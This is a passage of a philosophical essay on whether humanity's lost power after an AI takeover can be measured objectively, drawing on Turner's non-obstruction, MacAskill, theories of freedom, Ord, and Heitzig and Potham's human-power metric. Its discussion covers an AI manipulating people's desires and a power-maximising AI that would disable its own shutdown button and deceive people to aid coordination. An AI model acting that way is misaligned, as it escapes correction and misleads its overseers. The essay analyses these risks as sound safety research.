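If the human goal has a weight of 0.1, an average of 0.95 guarantees that *a* is at least 0.5, but an average of 0.9 allows *a* to be 0. With a thousand equally weighted goals, the average has to exceed 0.999 to rule out a value of 0 for any particular goal. Giving the human goal a much larger weight would help, but someone would first have to know what that goal was.

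So Turner can't derive his premise just from the fact that people have a lot of power. He also needs the human goal to be fairly ordinary, so that people can pursue it with the same energy, materials and skills that help with most other goals. His remarks about additivity and history are reasons to think it is.

### What people can do and what they will do

People who can achieve what they value may still follow a policy that is worth much less to them than the best one available. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of an immortal dictator with permanent control of the world. The dictator could create a wonderful society, but might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might choose never to learn it. Humanity, considered as a single agent, could then have a very high attainable utility but never achieve it.

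Turner's premise is about what people can attain, so this isn't a counterexample to it. The same distinction affects how much MacAskill's main argument counts against the premise. He argues that humanity could avoid extinction and permanent disempowerment and still end up with a future far worse than it could have been. To illustrate, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding such catastrophes this century, and that if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. He says these figures are close to his own views. Guaranteeing survival would add 2% of the best feasible value (20% of 10%), while making every surviving future ideal would add 72% (80% of 90%).

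He is pessimistic partly because a very good future may depend on getting many separate things right, including population size, the treatment of digital minds, the nature of wellbeing and the allocation of resources in space. He suggests modelling the value of the future as the product of these factors. With five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average product is about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores above 0.48.

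But the model draws the factors at random, and people in control don't have to leave them to chance. A perfect planner who could set all five would set each close to 1, so the product would also be close to 1. The model therefore bears on what people will attain, but it bears on what they can attain only if some factor can't be raised from a low value.

MacAskill's doubts about whether people will agree on what is good, or act on it, also concern people's choices. He estimates that billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, although a 5% return on their wealth would be about $800 billion, and he treats this as weak evidence that greater wealth won't make people much more altruistic. He also worries about groups that threaten each other. If they spent 1% of all resources on carrying out their threats, and the harm weighed a hundred times as much as the good the same resources could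 do, the future would be worse than extinction, even if people controlled everything throughout.

Bad choices can, however, reduce what people can attain later. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5% by locking in more authoritarian control and reducing cultural and moral diversity. If civilisation without the government has a value of 1, creating the government lowers the expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. One 5% loss is not a catastrophe, but fourteen such losses, compounded, would leave less than half the original value. Turner could say that people who can't undo these decisions no longer control the future, but they would have lost control through their own choices and not to an AI.

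Ignorance can also turn a problem about choice into a problem about ability. People who control the universe but don't know what would make it good may have no realistic way to find a successful policy, like the safe's owner who doesn't know the code. Turner seems to mean ability in this more realistic sense, since he includes competence among the things people need. If so, MacAskill's claim that very good futures are a narrow target does count against the premise, because people are less likely to find a narrow target.

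### Easygoing and fussy views

How narrow the target is depends on what is valuable. MacAskill measures the value of futures using gambles, so a future has half the value of the best feasible one if it is as good as a gamble with even odds of that best future or extinction. He calls a moral view *easygoing* if a wide range of futures come close to the best feasible one, and *fussy* if only a narrow range do.

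His test case is a "common-sense utopia" in our solar system, with a hundred billion people alive at any time. They are all happy and free to live almost as they like, with little suffering and a restored natural world. On an additive view of value with no upper limit, this utopia achieves a tiny fraction of the value possible. On such views, it also matters greatly how people use resources, because the best uses are probably far better than nearly all the others.

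Whether a view with an upper limit on value is easygoing depends on how it combines good and bad things. Suppose *x* star systems full of good things have a value of *x*/(1 + *x*), which never reaches 1. One star system is then worth 1/2. Now suppose a civilisation fills 10²² star systems, and one of them contains only bad things of equal weight. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula, the value is almost 1. If we apply the formula to the good and the bad separately and then subtract, the value is about 1 − 1/2, so one bad star system removes half the value of the whole future.

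It also matters whether the limit applies to the whole universe or only to the difference humanity makes. If it applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, our part is too small for the limit to matter much, and value is practically additive again. MacAskill concludes that a view is probably easygoing only if it sets a low limit on the difference humanity makes and subtracts the bad from the good before applying that limit.

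He finds such views implausible. Suppose a million galaxies of bad things exactly cancel out a larger number of galaxies of good things, so the future is only as good as extinction. On these views, adding a common-sense utopia around a single star would make the future at least half as good as the best feasible one, which seems far too large an effect.

An easygoing view would also help with another difficulty for Turner, that people don't all have the same goal. Suppose ten groups each control a tenth of the universe, and each wants as much as possible of something the others consider worthless. If value is additive for all of them, each group gets a tenth of the value it would get from controlling everything, and dividing the resources differently can't raise the average. But some groups may be easier to satisfy. In MacAskill's example, people who want a common-sense utopia take the Milky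 Way and total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, take all the other galaxies, so both groups get nearly everything they want.

If people did share one goal and could find the best plan for it, their attainable utility would depend on their view of value and on how much they controlled:

| View of value | People control everything within reach | People control one star system |
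|---|---|---|
| Additive, with no limit | high | almost nothing |
| Low limit, with bad subtracted from good first | high | fairly high |
| Low limit, with good and bad counted separately | high if they can prevent nearly all bad things | fairly high if they can prevent most bad things |
| A past event has ruined everything | nothing | nothing |

With complete control and perfect planning, people who keep power can still achieve what they value even on most fussy views, because they could hit a narrow target. The exceptions are goals that the past has ruined, or that depend on something people have lost and can't replace. If people control only a small part of what is within reach, the premise requires a low upper limit on value. If they are also ordinary planners who may miss a narrow target, it requires an easygoing view.

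Common sense seems to favour this view. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, intuition suggests that no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. MacAskill shares this intuition but thinks it is probably mistaken.

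## Whether lost human ability can be measured without judging what is valuable

Turner calls an asteroid strike an objective catastrophe, and "objective" could mean three things here. It could mean that people are in fact less able to survive after the strike, whatever anyone thinks about it. It could mean that the strike makes nearly any goal harder to achieve, so we can know that people have lost something without knowing what they want. Or it could mean that calling the strike a catastrophe requires no moral judgement.

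An event can be objective in one of these ways but not in the others. Turner's shoe agent loses everything it cares about when someone ties the first shoe. This is as much a fact as the damage from an asteroid, but it holds for very few goals. A dictator imprisoned after a revolution loses the ability to pursue nearly any goal, yet most people would be pleased. The revolution is a catastrophe for the dictator by Turner's definition, which can be applied without moral judgement. But the definition alone gives nobody a reason to prevent the revolution. That would also require the moral judgement that it is bad for this person to lose this ability.

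### What a measurement has to specify

Even the claim that a loss is a fact needs some preparation. Suppose a storm destroys the only bridge to an island. To say how much ability people have lost, someone has to make several decisions, and each can make the loss look large or small:

| Decision | Answer that makes the loss large | Answer that makes the loss small |
|---|---|---|
| Whose ability counts | The islanders' | Everyone's in the country |
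| What people can do | What they know how to do now | Anything physically possible, such as building boats from driftwood |
| Which goals count | Working or seeing friends on the mainland | Fishing, keeping bees or being left alone |
| How much each goal weighs | Most of the weight on work | Equal weight on all of these goals |
| Over what time span | The month after the storm | The next fifty years, if a new bridge opens in two |
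| How large a loss is catastrophic | Losing one's job | Losing nearly everything |

Once someone has made these decisions, the size of the loss is a matter of fact, and people with very different values should arrive at the same number. Similarly, statisticians compiling a consumer price index have to decide which goods to include and how much weight to give each, but after that the rate of inflation doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

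Weights for the islanders' present goals are easier to defend because a survey could supply them, just as statisticians use household surveys to learn what people buy. But Turner's measure is meant to cover goals that people don't have, and no survey can determine how much those should count.

### Comparing each goal with itself

One way to avoid weights is to never add different goals together. Turner does this in a later essay on *corrigibility*, which he defines as a property of an AI that lets people correct it and doesn't manipulate them. He argues that people really want corrigibility for the sake of *non-obstruction*, which means that the AI doesn't get in their way, whatever they turn out to want.

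The definition reuses pol from the revised measure of power, which here gives the policy that a human with goal *P* would follow. An AI with policy π is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals *S* if, for every *P* in *S*,

$$V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{on} \mid \pi) \;\ge\; V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{off} \mid \pi).$$

The left-hand side is how well the human would do at *P* after switching the AI on, and the right-hand side is how well they would do with it off. If the inequality holds for every goal in *S*, the human's average ability across those goals can't fall, whatever their weights.

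Turner illustrates this with a small game. With the AI off, a person can choose donuts or dogs. With it on, the AI chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs, and the person has no further say. Choosing donuts obstructs everyone who would rather have dogs, choosing dogs obstructs everyone who would rather have donuts, and choosing pancakes obstructs everyone who likes either of the others better. An AI that can't respond to what the person wants will obstruct somebody's goal whatever it does. But an AI that gave the person a lot of money and then shut itself off might obstruct very few goals.

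Non-obstruction avoids weights, but Turner still has to choose which goals to include in *S*, a time span and a threshold. He leaves out silly goals, because every AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI. He also describes an AI that helps with most things but prevents torture, and he thinks an AI that didn't serve clearly immoral goals would be misused less. Leaving torture out of *S* is a moral judgement, though not a controversial one. He suggests a time span of something like a year and a threshold that allows a small decrease.

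The comparison with "off" can also mislead. If people who left this AI off would soon die because of a different AI, then this AI would count as non-obstructive even if it killed them. Turner responds by imagining people pursuing their goals without the AI for a limited period, such as a month, and applying the test with some common sense.

### What would a person with that goal do?

A reader of the essay objected that Turner relies heavily on pol, which has to describe how a human would behave under any goal. Turner accepts that nobody can write this function down, but says that this doesn't matter for a conceptual tool and that any analysis that ignored people's mental abilities would be obviously flawed. He adds that if people were far more intelligent than a paperclip maximiser, switching it on might hardly affect their prospects, so whether the machine is a catastrophe can depend on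 pol.

Another critic argued that non-obstruction gives poor protection if pol describes people as better planners than they are. An AI could then pass the test for every goal while arranging things so that people do well if they make no mistakes and terribly otherwise. In the critic's example, even a gift of money leaves a person worse off by their own standards. The person wants to reduce some quantity, but a hidden bug in their software drops the minus sign, so all their efforts increase it, and more money lets them increase it further.

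If pol describes people as possibly bad planners, the test has a different fault. Suppose people don't know whether they want *P* or *Q*, and their present plan is the best possible for *Q* but only 40% as good as the best plan for *P*. An AI knows of a plan that is 99% as good for *Q* and much better for *P*. Telling them about it would help them greatly, but they would do 1% worse if their goal turned out to be *Q*, so a strictly non-obstructive AI could not tell them.

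Turner agreed that this was a problem and suggested a margin, under which people would need to keep at least 98% of what they could have achieved for each goal. This solves the case above, but somebody has to pick the margin. The critic at first preferred to maximise a total over all the goals, then decided that this looked nothing like corrigibility. A total would also have required weights again, to set how much of one goal is worth giving up for another.

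Turner replied that he had offered non-obstruction as a way of understanding corrigibility, not as a rule for an AI to follow. That is a fair answer about corrigibility, but measuring a loss still requires an actual pol. Psychology can supply part of it, since experiments can show how well people plan and how often they make mistakes. But someone must also decide whether to describe people as they are in a panic or after a year's reflection, and with or without expert advice. For goals a person doesn't have, there may be no fact about how she would act. To say how a pacifist would act if she wanted to win a war, one has to decide whether to imagine her with her present scruples and her present ignorance of weapons.

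### An AI that changes what people want

These difficulties are greater if the AI can change people's goals. Suppose Ann wants to write songs, and an AI persuades her that she would rather play a simple game all day. It does nothing else, so she still has her piano and her talent. If she tried, she could achieve 0.8 of what there is to achieve in songwriting and 0.9 in the game. Her ability can be measured in at least three ways:

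| What is measured | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her success at whatever she wants at the time | 0.8 | 0.9 | A gain |
| How well she could do at each goal if she had it | Songs 0.8, game 0.9 | Songs 0.8, game 0.9 | No change |
| Her success at her original goal, given what she will now do | 0.8 | 0 | A total loss |

Choosing the right row is an old problem in the philosophy of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) discusses a slave who is perfectly content. If freedom meant being able to do what one wants, this slave would be free, and anyone could become freer by wanting less. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared becoming freer in this way to curing the pain of a wounded leg by cutting the leg off. Measuring Ann's success by her new goal has the same fault.

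Defenders of negative liberty, which is the absence of obstacles, usually say instead that a person is free when nobody prevents them from doing whatever they *might* want to do. This definition is close to Turner's idea of power, since both consider goals that people don't actually have. It correctly counts the slave as unfree, because he would be stopped if he ever wanted to leave. But Ann could still write songs if she wanted to, so such a measure shows no loss when an AI changes only her desires.

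Non-obstruction can detect what has happened to Ann if pol(*P*) describes someone who starts with the goal *P* and may be talked out of it. Turner gives the example of a shopper who asks an AI for help choosing shoes. If the shopper ends up with blue shoes whatever colour they first wanted, the AI has probably manipulated them, and it has obstructed nearly every preference they might have had. This amounts to using the last row of the table.

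However, some changes that most people would welcome also count as losses under the last row. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a woman who drives to the tobacconist's because she craves cigarettes, although she would much rather catch a train and be rid of the craving. If a treatment cured her, she would no longer satisfy her old desire to smoke. To avoid calling the cure a loss, one has to say that her wish to catch the train was more truly hers. Berlin warned that tyrants use this kind of claim to override what people say they want.

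The philosopher John Christman proposes judging how people formed their desires, without judging what the desires are for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he counts people as free in this respect if they reached a desire through rational reflection on the options available, and as unfree if it came from pressure, manipulation or ignorance. One could therefore use Ann's old goal if the AI had manipulated her, and her new one if it had given her good reasons. This avoids deciding whether songs are better than games, but it requires a standard for manipulation and for which options are reasonable. Formal work on human control hasn't removed the need for such a standard. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define an AI that people can reliably shut down, and they note that their definition still allows the AI to influence people's preferences as long as it does enough good to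 compensate.

### Traffic lights and religion

Philosophers and economists who tried to measure freedom have also disagreed about whether to count options or to judge them. In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed how little it takes to end up with pure counting. They made three assumptions about how much freedom of choice a set of options offers:

- Any two sets with only one option offer the same freedom.
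- Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which offers more freedom.

Being able only to walk is then as good as being able only to cycle. If the bus is added to both, being able to walk or take the bus is as good as being able to cycle or take the bus. Repeating such steps shows that any two sets of the same size are equally good and that a larger set is always better. Ranking sets by their number of options is therefore the only ranking that satisfies all three assumptions. Pattanaik and Xu took this as a reason to doubt the assumptions, which ignore how similar the options are. For example, a blue bus adds very little for someone who can already take a red one.

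Amartya Sen had another objection to counting options. A person choosing among three options they consider excellent seems to have more freedom than a person choosing among three they consider dreadful, although the number is the same. If he is right, we can't measure people's freedom without knowing how valuable their options are.

Charles Taylor made a related point in 1979 by comparing traffic lights with a ban on religion. Communist Albania had abolished religious worship but had few traffic lights, while people in London could worship as they liked but often had to stop at red lights. Counting the acts that each government prevented might make Albania the freer country, which Taylor thought absurd. Religion matters more to people than crossing a junction without waiting, so any sensible comparison has to account for that difference.

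The same thing can happen with an average of attainable utilities. Suppose there are 1,000 goals. Traffic lights lower the attainable utility of 600 of them by 0.01 each, and a ban on religion lowers the attainable utility of 5 religious goals by 0.9 each. With equal weights, the traffic lights lower the total by 6 and the ban lowers it by 4.5. The ban counts as worse only if each religious goal is weighted over a third more heavily than each of the others.

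In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Ian Carter defends a measure that doesn't depend on values. He argues that freedom is valuable apart from what one is free to do, partly because people don't know what they will want later. If that is why freedom matters, weighting options by their present value defeats the purpose. He proposes measuring the physical extent of people's possible actions in space and time, which also prevents anyone from increasing the total by giving one action several names. A defender could answer Taylor that religion takes up much of people's lives, and that a state able to abolish it must prevent many other acts as well.

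Turner's reason for caring about ability is much like Carter's. The designers of an AI want it to remain able to do many things because they can't yet specify the right one. But ignorance of future goals supports equal weights only if people have no idea what they will want, and they usually have some idea. For example, people are far more likely to want to eat than to build red cubes.

### A measure of human power with its value judgements in view

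Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have tried to turn human power into something that an AI could calculate and increase. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, they avoid people's actual goals because these change and can't be reliably inferred from behaviour. A goal in their measure is simply a set of states that a person might want to bring about. *V*(*s*, *g*) is the probability that a person in state *s* would achieve goal *g*, given how people really behave. It therefore lies between 0 and 1 for every goal, which removes the arbitrary scales that affected the comparison of positions A and B. A person's power, in bits, is

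$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

If someone can choose with certainty between *k* goals, *W* is the logarithm of *k*, so here Heitzig and Potham agree with Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule. They depart from it when success is uncertain, because they set ζ = 2, which favours reliability. A choice between two sure outcomes is then worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes is worth 0 bits, because each outcome contributes one-quarter and the logarithm of their sum, 1, is 0. Setting ζ = 2 also separates the two robots outside the workshop and the storeroom, which both have a POWER of 1/2. The robot that is certain to achieve one goal has 0 bits, and the one with an even chance at either has −1 bit.

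Their model also accounts for people's limited ability to choose well. In one version, people are more likely to pick better options than worse ones, but they make more mistakes as the number of options grows. If β measures how reliably they choose and ζ = 2, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, or 19 when β = 3. A person with 19 options then has about 2.4 bits of power, while a person with 100 has only about 1.5, although counting options would rank the second person far higher. How much power people have therefore depends on how they behave, as it should, but also on how strongly the measure favours reliability.

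To combine different people's power, Heitzig and Potham compute 2^(−ξ*W*) for each person and add up the results. People with very little power contribute most to the sum, and those with enormous power contribute almost nothing. An AI tries to keep the sum small over time, and further parameters set how much the future counts and how far a good period can make up for a bad one.

They choose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice. Suppose two people each have two options. If one loses their choice entirely, no increase in the other's power can make up for it, because the sum rises from 1 to more than 1. With three such people, however, the sum starts at 1.5. If one loses their last choice and the other two each end up with more than four options, the sum falls below 1.5, and the measure counts the change as an improvement. With ξ = 2, at least four other people would have to gain to make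 up for the loss. Nobody can discover the right value of ξ by studying the world, because it expresses how much inequality is acceptable.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from explicit axioms and call its six parameters "normative". One axiom, neutrality, makes a person's power depend only on how many goals they can achieve to each degree, and not on which goals these are. This amounts to judging that all goals count equally. Much also depends on who writes the list of goals, since splitting a goal still gives it more influence. The main requirement for the list is that every state belongs to at least one goal, which many different lists satisfy. Heitzig and Potham warn that a poor choice of possible goals could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate result, and that in very large settings it may be difficult to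 decide who counts as human.

Counting every possible goal equally can still be useful. In one simulation, a robot shared a small grid with a person who wanted to reach a square behind a locked door. The robot had no information about that goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way.

Other consequences of the measure are more debatable. Heitzig and Potham expect that the AI would usually disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. They say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as measured. This defence is weak, because Heitzig and Potham also say that their measure will almost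 certainly miss important aspects of power, and that the AI should therefore not maximise it fully. Someone who values honesty could also accept the measurements of power and still object to the AI deceiving people.

A sum over all possible goals doesn't change if an AI changes only what Ann wants. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle way in which the AI forms beliefs about people's actual goals and gives the likelier ones more weight. That would stop red cubes from counting as much as food. But it could also give the AI a reason to persuade people to want things that are easy to get, unless the designers prevented it from changing the weights this way.

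### Catastrophe as lost potential

The philosopher Toby Ord also defines catastrophe by what people could achieve. In *The Precipice* (2020), an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the possible futures that remain open to us. An event can therefore be an existential catastrophe before anyone suffers from it, for instance if it permanently prevents a good future.

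Ord counts as possible even things that people haven't yet invented the means to do. His idea of potential is therefore closer to optimal value than to the abilities pol describes. After the fire that destroyed every medical book, for instance, people would keep most of their potential as long as they could eventually rediscover medicine. A temporary collapse of civilisation might be a catastrophe on Turner's definition, depending on the time span, but not on Ord's.

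Ord's definition also depends more openly on value. Counting possible futures would be pointless, because a disaster could leave billions of slightly different miserable ones. To know whether a disaster has destroyed most of our potential, we need to know how good the remaining futures are compared with those we have lost. Ord doesn't settle exactly how to make this comparison, but he mentions, as one possibility, comparing the best future still open with the best that was open before.

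Suppose an event permanently confines people to MacAskill's common-sense utopia in the solar system. How much potential they have lost depends on whether value keeps adding up across galaxies or has a low upper limit. People can disagree about that while agreeing about which places humanity can still reach, so more facts about human ability would not settle the disagreement. Turner's measure has the same problem, because its result depends on how many of the goals it includes concern distant galaxies.

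### Extreme losses and uneven ones

The case for objectivity is strongest when the loss is extreme, because then the weights hardly matter. Suppose each goal's attainable utility lies between 0 and 1. An event lowers most of them by at least *d*, while the rest may stay the same or rise by any amount. If the goals in the second group have a combined weight of *ε*, the average must fall as long as

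$$\varepsilon < \frac{d}{1+d}.$$

If exceptional goals have a total weight of *ε* and every other goal loses at least *d* in attainable utility, the weighted losses add up to at least (1 − *ε*)*d*, and the gains can't exceed *ε*. If an asteroid lowers most attainable utilities by 0.7, the exceptional goals would need more than 41% of the weight to raise the average, even if they all went from complete failure to complete success. Someone would have to care enormously about goals such as ending all human activity. But if an event lowers most attainable utilities by only 0.1, exceptions with a little over 9% of the weight can be enough to raise the average.

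The other decisions matter less in extreme cases too. After a strike that kills everyone, the result is the same whether pol describes brilliant or careless planners, and whether the time span is a year or a century. The same is largely true if a misaligned AI takes control of everything and leaves people dead or permanently helpless. If we ask only about human ability, the loss is a fact about the world and holds for nearly any goal that people might have. Turner's conjecture is mainly about such events, so he doesn't need a precise measure to recognise them.

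Even so, the claim that no moral judgement is involved is too strong. A person who thinks the world would be better without people could accept that everyone had lost the ability to do anything and still deny that this was a catastrophe. The judgement is easy to overlook because almost everybody shares it. People who disagree about religion, politics and the value of distant galaxies all need to be alive and have some influence to get what they want, so each has their own reason to call the loss terrible.

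People's values affect the result much more when losses are smaller or less even. In gradual disempowerment, for example, people may become richer but less influential. Suppose their average success at private goals rises from 0.5 to 0.7, while their success at competitive goals, which involve outbidding or outvoting others, falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Overall ability falls if the competitive goals get more than a third of the weight and rises if they get less, so two people who agree on all four numbers but weight the goals differently could disagree about whether humanity had gained or lost power.

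If the change was gradual enough to alter what people wanted, they might also disagree about whether to weight abilities by their old preferences or their new ones. A single figure for lost power would hide these disagreements. Reporting the change in each kind of ability separately would at least show which part of the dispute was about the facts.
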